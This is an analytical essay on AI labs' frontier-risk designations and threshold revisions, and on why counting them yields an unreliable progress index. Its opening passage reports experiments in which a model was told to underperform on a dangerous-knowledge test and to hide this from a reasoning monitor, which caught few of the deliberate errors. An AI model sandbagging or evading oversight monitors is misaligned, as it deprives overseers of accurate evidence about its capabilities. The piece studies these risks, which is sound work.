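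Models may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. On a software engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's.

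Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so they don't show that it underperforms on its own initiative. But OpenAI concluded that its own tests probably could not detect such behaviour reliably. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra could solve maths problems equivalent to 30.9 minutes of human work without writing out any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that prior exposure to the problems might have inflated this result. If the result is accurate, monitors that depend on written reasoning will have less evidence to examine.

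Deliberate underperformance matters much more for ruling out a capability than for demonstrating one, because a model can fail a test it could have passed but can't fake a working attack on a browser. OpenAI's positive finding on cyber attack is therefore more reliable than its negative findings on Critical biology and self-improvement. As models become better at recognising tests, a company with a rule-out standard should become less willing to trust low scores and more willing to designate.

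### Who decides

The limit *a* also depends on who applies it, and all three companies leave that to insiders. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. At Google, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether a deployment's risk is acceptable.

Outside testers such as SecureBio and Irregular supply evidence, but the companies decide the designation. The companies also want to release their models, and a new tier can bring delays and expensive safeguards, so they have a reason to set *a* higher than an outsider would. They don't always act on it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But even two honest executives could look at model B and disagree about whether a 30% chance is tolerable, and the public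 would see only the final label.

### Why precaution is good practice and bad measurement

The best argument for precaution is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that missing a crossing costs *M* and applying unnecessary safeguards costs *F*. If *p* is the chance that the model exceeds the threshold, a company should apply the safeguards when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

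This gives a limit of

*a* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The limit is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 10% if missing a crossing is nine times as bad. For a threshold that concerns thousands of deaths, a ratio of nine seems modest, and a much lower limit would be easy to defend.

Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it applied them to Opus 4. OpenAI outlined its preparations for High biological capability in June 2025, the month before it launched ChatGPT agent. A company that waits for proof before it starts building safeguards could have a dangerous model in use before they are ready.

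A limit of zero would make little sense because precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its internal monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers. It also expects Astra's safety checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems. In biology tests, Astra wrongly refused about 2.2% of harmless requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol. These drawbacks seem small next to the harm of a successful biological attack, which supports a low limit.

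The same formula shows why precaution makes the label an unreliable measure of progress. The limit depends on *F* and *M*, which are not properties of the model. If a company finds a cheaper way to monitor its models, *F* falls and the company should designate a model at a lower probability. If it decides that an attack would be worse than it had assumed, *M* rises, with the same effect. In both cases, an index would record progress even if no model had improved.

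A precautionary label can also stay in place for a long time without adding much information. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and still called the designation precautionary for Astra in September 2026, although its models had changed a great deal in those fourteen months. A plain count would give Astra one point each for biology and cyber attack, even though a laboratory study could still overturn the biology designation and no further test could disprove a working attack on a browser.

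## How the thresholds changed under the same names

A company can also change what a designation means by rewriting the policy behind it. Between October 2024 and July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made eleven such revisions, about one every two months. The tier names often stayed the same, so two announcements that use the same name may refer to different tests.

The table lists these revisions and each policy's first version. It omits Anthropic's version 3.2, which changed only the oversight of Risk Reports.

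| Date | Policy | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version; ASL numbers describe both models and safeguards |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Four risk levels, with scores before and after mitigation |
| May 2024 | Google 1.0 | First version; Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in four domains |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | ASL numbers describe safeguards only; autonomous replication no longer triggers ASL-3 |
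| February 2025 | Google 2.0 | One weapons level replaces separate levels for amateurs and experts |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Two AI research thresholds replace one; new weapons threshold for state programmes |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Two capability thresholds replace four risk levels |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security excludes more kinds of insider |
| September 2025 | Google 3.0 | Weapons and cyber levels refer to expected harm; new level for manipulation |
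| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No definitions of future ASLs; new set of thresholds |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | New two-part test for automated AI research |
| April 2026 | Google 3.1 | Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) below the CCLs |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | New definition of CB-2 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Stricter test for accelerated AI research |

### The end of the ASL ladder

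Anthropic's first policy committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model exceeded certain capabilities. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

In October 2024, version 2.0 made ASL a label for safeguards alone. It also changed autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), reaching the checkpoint leads to further evaluation and faster preparation of stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not call for ASL-3. The same model could therefore have triggered ASL-3 in September 2024 but not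 in November.

Version 2.0 also changed how early a designation would come. Anthropic had previously specified its tests in advance and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective computation, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The buffer was the distance between current models and a dangerous capability. If effective computation grows ninefold a year, as in one of Anthropic's own examples, a sixfold buffer lasts

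ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years

or about ten months. Since version 2.0 there has been no fixed buffer, because Anthropic considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise one. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the old buffer. Two identical models could therefore have received the same designation at quite different distances from the danger.

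In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each ASL by the time it had models at the level below. It committed instead to reconsidering its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a serious problem for a common scale, which assumes that a model at a given level in biology is at the matching level in AI research. If one model can help a novice make a weapon but can't do a junior researcher's job, and another has the opposite strengths, a single level can't describe both.

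The safeguards behind the ASL-3 label have changed too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The previous version's security standard had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. The argument is reasonable, but someone relying on the April definition of ASL-3 would have overestimated the security that Opus 4 required in May.

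Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has used ASLs only to describe the protections on its existing models. It found that a specific list of controls was "overly rigid" for future capabilities. An index based on ASL numbers therefore has no defined step above ASL-3, and could stay flat even if Anthropic's models become much more dangerous.

### Successive tests for automated AI research

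Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced a threshold for AI research, and version 2.1 split it in two. The lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the upper one was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would meet if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

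Claude Opus 4.6 can be scored approximately under both versions. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the lower threshold, which version 3.0 removed two weeks later. Opus 4.6 was probably also below the new threshold, because a model that can't do all of a junior researcher's work is unlikely to double the pace of the whole field.

Opus 4.6 is rated "not crossed" under both versions, but the rating means something different in each. Under version 2.2, it meant that the model fell short of fully automating entry-level research. Under version 3.0, it would mean only that the model fell short of doubling the pace of progress. A later model could therefore automate all entry-level research and still be rated "not crossed" under version 3.0, if the pace of progress did not double.

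Readers soon pointed out that the new wording could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the rate of progress. It also added a second way to cross the threshold, by replacing the company's research staff, and changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 rate to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

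A hypothetical example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose that AI progress averaged 10 units a year from 2018 to 2024, which was also the fastest extended rate that Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI. Research has since become harder, so progress without AI would have fallen to 6 units a year. With AI, it is 14. Leaving aside the other conditions, the three versions give these results:

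| Version | Rate required | Met at 14 units a year? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2 × 10 = 20 | No |
| 3.1 | 2 × 6 = 12 | Yes |
| 3.4 | The higher of 2 × 6 and 2 × 10, which is 20 | No |

The company would have crossed the threshold in April and dropped back below it in July, although neither its models nor its rate of progress had changed.

Anthropic would presumably call the April result a drafting accident, which its July revision corrected. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 minor and wrote that they did not significantly alter the policy's substance. In the changelog, it called them mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in this threshold.

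### The rewrite of CB-2

In version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the predecessor of CB-2, the upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, covered help to state programmes with moderate resources. Version 3.0 broadened it to threat actors in general, and Anthropic replaced that wording three months later.

| | February to May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors, for example expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist |
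| How much help | "Significantly help" | Substitute for the specialist, from design to deployment |
| Compared with | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Novel weapons | In the heading only | In the heading and the definition |
| Severity of harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Read literally, the old wording required very little of the model. An assistant that summarises papers, checks calculations and writes code could significantly help a team with its own experts, even if it supplied nothing the team lacked. Many ordinary models could have met this part of the definition long before any could replace a specialist, so the severity of the harm was the only demanding condition.

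The new wording requires much more help but somewhat less harm. Three hypothetical models show the effect.

| Model | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| R halves the time an expert-backed team needs to make and deploy a novel weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, but can't replace a specialist | Met | Not met |
| S replaces the specialist for a novel weapon about as damaging as COVID-19 | Not met | Met |
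| T replaces the specialist for a novel weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 | Met | Met |

An index builder can't simply discount the older findings as easier to reach, because S would meet only the newer wording. In practice, R is probably more common, because models tend to become useful for parts of a job before they can do all of it. The rewrite therefore probably delayed designations overall.

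I think Anthropic's stated reason for rewriting the threshold, to match its threat model more closely, is a good one. A threshold that ordinary assistants meet can't help the company decide when to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic also left the planned safeguards for CB-2 unchanged in the rewrite.

A sceptic could reply that a company that finds its models close to a threshold has an obvious interest in raising it. We can't tell from the published wording which motive mattered more. Either way, a model like R would have added to an index in April but not in June.

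A threshold's name can also change while its definition stays the same. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic had a threshold called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". By version 3.4, Anthropic had renamed it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" without changing the definition. An index that matched thresholds by name would record one threshold removed and another added, when only the name had changed.

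### OpenAI's medium ratings

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. OpenAI scored each model twice in each category, before and after mitigation. A model could score high before mitigation and medium once OpenAI had trained it to refuse dangerous requests and added other safeguards.

OpenAI could release the model only if its second score was medium or lower. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) describes this limit and its replacement in the April 2025 revision. OpenAI now uses only two levels, High and Critical, and assesses safeguards separately, so it can release a model rated High.

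OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and treated it as High in biology. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have launched it only if the company had scored it medium or lower after mitigation. The first High label on a released product therefore resulted partly from the new format. If an index used the scores after mitigation, no released OpenAI model, however capable, could have exceeded medium before April 2025.

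The new framework has no equivalent of the older medium rating. OpenAI had rated its reasoning model o1 medium for weapons and for persuasion. The weapons rating would now probably be "below High", since the later o3 did not reach High either. A low weapons rating would also become "below High", so the new framework does not distinguish low from medium. OpenAI removed the persuasion category altogether.

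The High threshold for biology also became narrower. In 2023, a model qualified if it gave people with basic training meaningful help to create a threat or enabled an expert to develop a novel one. The current High threshold keeps only the first criterion. Critical covers experts, but only if the novel threat is highly dangerous. A model that enabled an expert to develop a less dangerous novel threat would have been High in 2023 and might reach neither threshold today.

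OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave three reasons for the revision: a sharper focus on specific risks, stronger requirements for minimising them, and clearer guidance on evaluation and disclosure. Goldman and Kahn found experts divided over the changes, with Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, among the critics. Separating capability from safeguards seems like an improvement to me, because a score that combines them can fall when a company adds a filter to an unchanged model. But it also means a "high" from 2024 and a "High" from 2026 don't belong in the same series.

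The rewrite that OpenAI promised in August 2026 had not appeared by the end of November. Axios reported that models were reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI wrote that it wanted to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in.

OpenAI's plans since August suggest that the tiers may become less important. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and mentioned a planned framework to codify such practices. A safety case is a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. In November, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.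 These reviews consider the model's access and safeguards as well as its capability. Anthropic similarly moved towards safety arguments in version 3.0. If OpenAI does the same, an index could lose the High and Critical labels as well as the ASL numbers.

### Google's levels across four versions

Google has kept the term Critical Capability Level since May 2024, but has repeatedly changed what the levels cover.

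| Domain | 1.0 (May 2024) | 2.0 (February 2025) | 3.0 (September 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Two levels, both for biology: amateurs with known threats, experts with novel ones | One level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One level, based on expected harm | Same, with a TCL below it |
| Cyber attack | Two levels: automated attacks and help for amateurs | Two levels: automated attacks and lower costs | One level, based on expected harm | One CCL |
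| AI research | Two levels: acceleration, for example threefold, and full automation | Two levels: acceleration, without a figure, and full automation | Same | Same |
| Manipulation | None | None | One level | One CCL |
| Loss of control | One level for self-sustaining copies | Levels for reasoning that could help a model evade oversight | Linked to AI research | A TCL for stealth and situational awareness |

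The weapons row shows part of the reason the companies' upper tiers don't match. Google's first policy had a level for experts developing novel biological threats, which resembled OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's CB-2. Google removed that level when it combined the weapons levels in version 2.0, so its record can't show a step from known to novel threats.

"Cyber uplift level 1" is the clearest case of a threshold that kept its name while its test changed. In version 2.0, a model reached it by cutting the cost or resources needed for high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Since version 3.0, the test has been whether the model creates additional expected harm at severe scale.

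Suppose a certain kind of attack costs $1 million to mount and a model reduces the cost to $80,000. This is more than a tenfold reduction, so the model meets the older test. If the lower cost leads to five more successful attacks a year, each causing $10 million in damage, the additional expected harm is $50 million a year. That is unlikely to be severe in the sense Google intends, so the model would probably not meet the newer test.

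Google reported cyber alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro before this change and for Gemini 3 Pro after it. The two alerts used different definitions of the level, so they alone can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was closer than Gemini 2.5 Pro to causing serious harm. Google presented the September 2025 definitions as sharper and aimed at the threats that need the strictest safeguards. As with CB-2, the change may well have improved the policy, but it means that results from before and after it don't form a consistent series.

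### Ambiguous thresholds and broken promises

Anthropic has given the fullest explanation of why thresholds need rewriting. It had expected that when a model crossed one, the evidence would create agreement about the risk and help persuade other companies and governments to act too. But the levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results.

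Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It applied safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for others to act. It also thought that no company could implement some of the higher-level safeguards alone. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Critics object more to the loss of commitments than to the wording. GovAI notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead, though it may still pause in others. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He describes flexibility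 as the new policy's fundamental design principle.

Anthropic is right that a company shouldn't keep a threshold it knows is badly drawn. But a threshold published in advance is valuable partly because the company can't adjust it after seeing the results, and frequent revisions weaken that protection. They also make the thresholds a less reliable measure of progress. A company can revise its thresholds and still use them to manage risk, but an index built on them needs thresholds that stay fixed or a record of how they changed.

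### Linking an old series to a new one

Statisticians who compile price indices have a standard way to handle this problem. A consumer price index follows the cost of a basket of goods, which goes out of date as people buy different things. When statisticians introduce a new basket, they price both baskets in the same month and calculate

link factor = old index ÷ new index

Suppose the old index stands at 120 in December, when the new one starts at 100. The link factor is 1.2, so if the new index reaches 105 a year later, the linked series stands at 105 × 1.2 = 126. The increase from 120 reflects only changes in prices, because the statisticians priced both baskets in December. If they had first priced the new basket in January, after dropping the old one, they couldn't have separated inflation from the change of basket.

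For designations, an overlap would mean scoring the same models under both versions of a policy. One model would rarely be enough, because a designation is a yes or no rather than a price. Suppose Anthropic ranked ten models by their ability to help with weapons and scored them all under both wordings of CB-2. If the six strongest met the old wording and only the three strongest met the new one, an index builder would know that the change affected the models ranked fourth to sixth. The comparison is this simple only if the new threshold is stricter for every model. With models like R and S, each wording would include some models that the other excluded, and no single link factor could correct for that.

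None of the three companies has published such a set of scores. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest, because each one covers all the company's public models under the thresholds in force at the time. A model that stays public through a revision can therefore receive a finding under both versions. But if the model is below both thresholds, as Opus 4.6 probably was in AI research, its findings don't show how far apart the thresholds are. Anthropic's changelog records when the wording changed, but not how many findings would have changed with it.

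OpenAI's published perplexity figures are easier to link. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports log-perplexity scores, where lower is better, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a more recent model. OpenAI measured all three on its current main dataset, so the scores are on the same scale. If OpenAI replaces the dataset, it can run the old models on the new one. Other companies' models are harder to add because the data comes from OpenAI's internal code.

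Repeating a designation is much harder than repeating a perplexity test. A company may need new laboratory trials and expert reviews. Anthropic found that its biology studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Companies also have little reason to spend that effort on old models when new ones need testing. When OpenAI replaces its framework, it could still create an overlap by scoring Astra and several weaker models under both versions before retiring the old one.

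## Counting, dating and scoring the designations

An index of designations starts with a dated list. The table lists ten designations that Anthropic and OpenAI made between May 2025 and the end of November 2026, and gives the policy version in force at the time of each.

| Date | Company | Model | Domain | Tier | Precautionary? | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Weapons | ASL-3 protections | Yes | 2.2 |
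| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical | High | Yes | 2 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5's reasoning model | Biological and chemical | High | Yes | 2 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | High | Yes | 2 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | High | Unclear | 2 |
| By 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber | High | Unclear | 2 |
| By 10 August 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Cyber | High | Unclear | 2 |
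| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber | Critical | No | 2 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical | High | Yes | 2 |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Cyber | Critical | Unclear | 2 |

OpenAI mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol's level in its first warning about Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported GPT-5.6 Cyber's level three days later. The dates in those two rows show when each designation was public, but OpenAI may have made the designations earlier.

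The list is more reliable for first crossings than for repeats, because companies announce a new tier prominently but often confirm an old one in a line or two of a system card. Later Claude models probably belong in the table too, because Anthropic still applies ASL-3 protections at its lower weapons threshold.

Google has no row because it had declared no CCL by November 2025, and no clear declaration has turned up since. The doubtful case is Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the model's safety work on 13 October. Zvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds". Those could be CCLs, the lower TCLs or alert thresholds, since Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CCLs and TCLs separately for weapons. If they are CCLs, the finding resembles the one that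 led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High.

Anthropic has two doubtful cases. Techkoll reported in November that the company had activated part of its policy, but did not identify which part. Anthropic's August Risk Report covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings at length and includes a section on the relevant models, so Anthropic may regard the threshold for this risk as crossed.

Other new models added no tier. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Carbon scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of whether they can be exploited, but the article gives no capability level. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and decided it reached neither CB-2 nor the threshold for automated research.

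In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi accepts the decision on CB-2 but disputes the one on research. He cites METR's estimate that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling. The estimate doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, because it concerned a different internal model, though one Zvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2. But with a central estimate of 1.9, it is hard to be confident that the factor is below 2. If Anthropic had decided the other way, the same model and evidence would have counted as a first crossing.

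### Three indices from one table

The first index counts every row and the second counts only first crossings. The third takes the highest tier each company has reached, counting ASL-3 protections or High as one step and Critical as two. It treats ASL-3 protections and High as equal for convenience, even though the two companies' biology thresholds differ. The table shows which company leads on three dates.

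| Date | All designations | First crossings | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | Anthropic, 1 to 0 | Anthropic, 1 to 0 | Anthropic |
| 31 August 2026 | OpenAI, 6 to 1 | OpenAI, 2 to 1 | Tie |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI, 9 to 1 | OpenAI, 3 to 1 | OpenAI |

At the end of August 2026, OpenAI had a sixfold lead, a narrow lead or no lead, depending on how the designations are scored. Its lead in November comes entirely from cyber attack designations and repeat designations. In biology alone, each company has crossed one threshold for the first time and moved up one step, and Anthropic did so 56 days earlier.

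The indices differ more sharply on whether progress is speeding up. The midpoint of the period from 22 May 2025 to 30 November 2026 is 24 February 2026, also the day version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect. The count of all designations rises from four in the first half to six in the second, which suggests that progress is accelerating, while first crossings fall from three to one, which suggests that it is slowing down.

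Neither trend is strong evidence. If designations arrived at a constant rate and independently of each other, the chance that at least six of ten would fall in the second half is

(210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 38%

If each of the four first crossings were independent and equally likely to fall in either half, the chance of at least three falling in the first half would be 5 ÷ 16, or about 31%. The designations are not independent, since Astra received two in three days, so the evidence is even weaker. If OpenAI had launched GPT-5.3-Codex three weeks later, each half would have had two first crossings.

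The highest-tier index can't show whether progress is accelerating. Across both companies it has risen twice, in May 2025 and September 2026, which gives only one gap, and acceleration means that the gaps are getting shorter. OpenAI also has no tier above Critical, so its line can't rise again under the current framework. An index of first crossings has a similar limit. OpenAI has made three of its six possible first crossings, and the index must slow as the rest run out, however fast the models improve.

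Both of these indices can stay flat while models change a great deal. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). An index of cyber tiers stays flat during that rise and goes up one step in February.

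Anthropic's weapons tier also leaves some progress out of the index. Zvi quotes an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports Anthropic's decision on CB-2. But the index has not changed, even though Mythos 5.2 saves nearly twice as much work as Opus 5.5.

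### Repeats and product names

Once a company's models have reached a tier, later models of similar strength reach it too. In a single domain,

designations per year = releases per year × share of releases at the tier

The share of releases that receive a designation is informative while it rises from zero to one. Once every release receives one, the count of designations equals the number of releases, so a company that goes from four releases a year to eight doubles its score.

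Adding the repeat designations missing from the table could change the lead twice without any new information about what a model can do. Anthropic has released at least eleven models since Opus 4 that could have added a designation: Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. If all of them carried ASL-3 protections, Anthropic's total would be 12, ahead of OpenAI's 9. But OpenAI has released at least eight models since GPT-5 that have no biology row in the table: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Cyber, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Cyber. Adding a row for each would put OpenAI back in front with 17.

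It is also unclear what counts as one model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 share an underlying model. Fable is widely available and has stricter safeguards for cyberattacks and biology. The two would count as two products but one underlying model.

OpenAI has similar cases. According to Axios, GPT-5.6 Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work in testing, and GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. Both models are designated High, though the difference matters to customers. In September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Counting dots as a separate model would include Astra's capabilities in the index twice.

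The next table shows how much the results depend on such choices. The last row counts Anthropic's two doubtful cases as separate first crossings and credits Google with two first crossings for Argon, because "various" means at least two.

| Rule | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | First half to second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designations in the dated list | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4 to 6 |
| With the probable repeats named above | 12 | 17 | 0 | 8 to 21 |
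| Without precautionary designations | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 to 5 |
| First crossings | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 to 1 |
| First crossings with the doubtful cases | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 to 5 |

Leaving out precautionary designations has the strangest result, although it might seem the most rigorous choice. The five remaining designations are all OpenAI's, for cyber attack, and date from April 2026 or later, so the count includes nothing for biology. In the last row, Anthropic and OpenAI tie, and first crossings speed up instead of slowing down. Both results come from two vague reports and part of a risk report.

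### Four dates for one capability

A timeline also needs a date for each designation, and several are available. The events behind Astra's cyber designation were:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Astra first has the capability | Unknown, but no later than the tests below if they were right |
| OpenAI's tests suggest that it might | The days before 7 August 2026 |
| OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical | The night of 6 August |
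| OpenAI publishes the warning | 7 August |
| OpenAI designates Astra Critical | 1 September |
| OpenAI releases Astra | 3 September |

The date in the first row matters most for measuring progress, and it is the only one nobody knows. A model changes throughout its training, and a company tests only some of the versions it saves. The capability must have appeared between the last version that lacked it and the first that had it. None of OpenAI's posts from August and September gives the date of an earlier negative test of Astra, so outsiders know the latest date the capability could have appeared but not the earliest.

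The measured speed also depends on which dates are used. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cyber attack on 5 February. The step from High to Critical took 183 days if it ended with the August warning and 208 days, or 14% longer, if it ended with the designation on 1 September. The warning is arguably the better match for February, because both came from a failure to rule out the tier. Most timelines would use the designation, since that is when the label appeared. Counting to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which announced the release, gives 210 days.

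A company may release a weaker version of a model than the strongest one it has had. METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A finding about the released version could therefore be lower than a finding about the internal one. A model that the company doesn't release may also be missing from the list, however capable it is. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it has no row.

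Safeguards can affect the date too. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. On 1 September, it announced both the designation and its judgement that the safeguards were good enough for release. Readers can't tell whether the evidence or the safeguards determined that date. If the safeguards had needed another month, OpenAI might have designated Astra on 1 September anyway, or it might have waited until October to announce both.

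Cost is another reason to put off a Critical designation. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But a top rating also signals to customers that the model is powerful, which a company preparing a launch may welcome. OpenAI issued its public warning 27 days before the release, which counts against the idea that it hid the problem for commercial reasons. These pressures differ between companies and over time, so the designation dates in an index would differ even if the capabilities arrived on the same day.

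### When each policy requires an assessment

OpenAI and Google both tie their assessments to deployments. Google repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the remaining risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a capability level. Some outsiders could therefore use a model before Google has formally assessed it.

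Anthropic has relied more on fixed time intervals. Its first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations. Anthropic finished one round three days late, said the extra time had allowed for better testing, and extended the interval to six months in October 2024. In May 2026 it refined its rules for updates between its periodic Risk Reports. Those reports have coverage dates as well as publication dates, so a finding can already be out of date when it is published.

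A simple calculation shows how a schedule can create a lead. Suppose that a company tests every *n* months and that a capability is equally likely to appear at any time between two tests. The average delay before the company finds it is

*n* ÷ 2 months

The average delay is one and a half months under Anthropic's first testing interval and three months under its second. If a rival with an identical model tested every month, its average delay would be half a month, and it would appear two and a half months ahead of Anthropic under the second interval. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in biology was less than two months, which a difference in testing schedules could easily produce.

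In practice, companies also test before major launches, and both of those biology designations came on launch days. Testing before launch shortens the delay but ties the designation date to the product calendar. A company that launches a model in May will look two months ahead of one that launches an equally capable model in July, even if the second company finished training first.

### Tiers with an order but no spacing

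Tiers form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no known distances between them. Similarly, someone who knows only that a runner came second can't tell whether she finished a minute or an hour behind the winner. OpenAI's framework ranks Critical above High, but doesn't establish whether the step between them is larger than the step from nothing to High.

Any scores that increase with the tier preserve the tiers' order equally well. Suppose two companies share a policy with three tiers in each of three domains. Company P has reached tier 2 in all three domains, while Company Q has reached tier 3 in one and tier 1 in the other two.

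| Points for tiers 1, 2 and 3 | Company P | Company Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | P |
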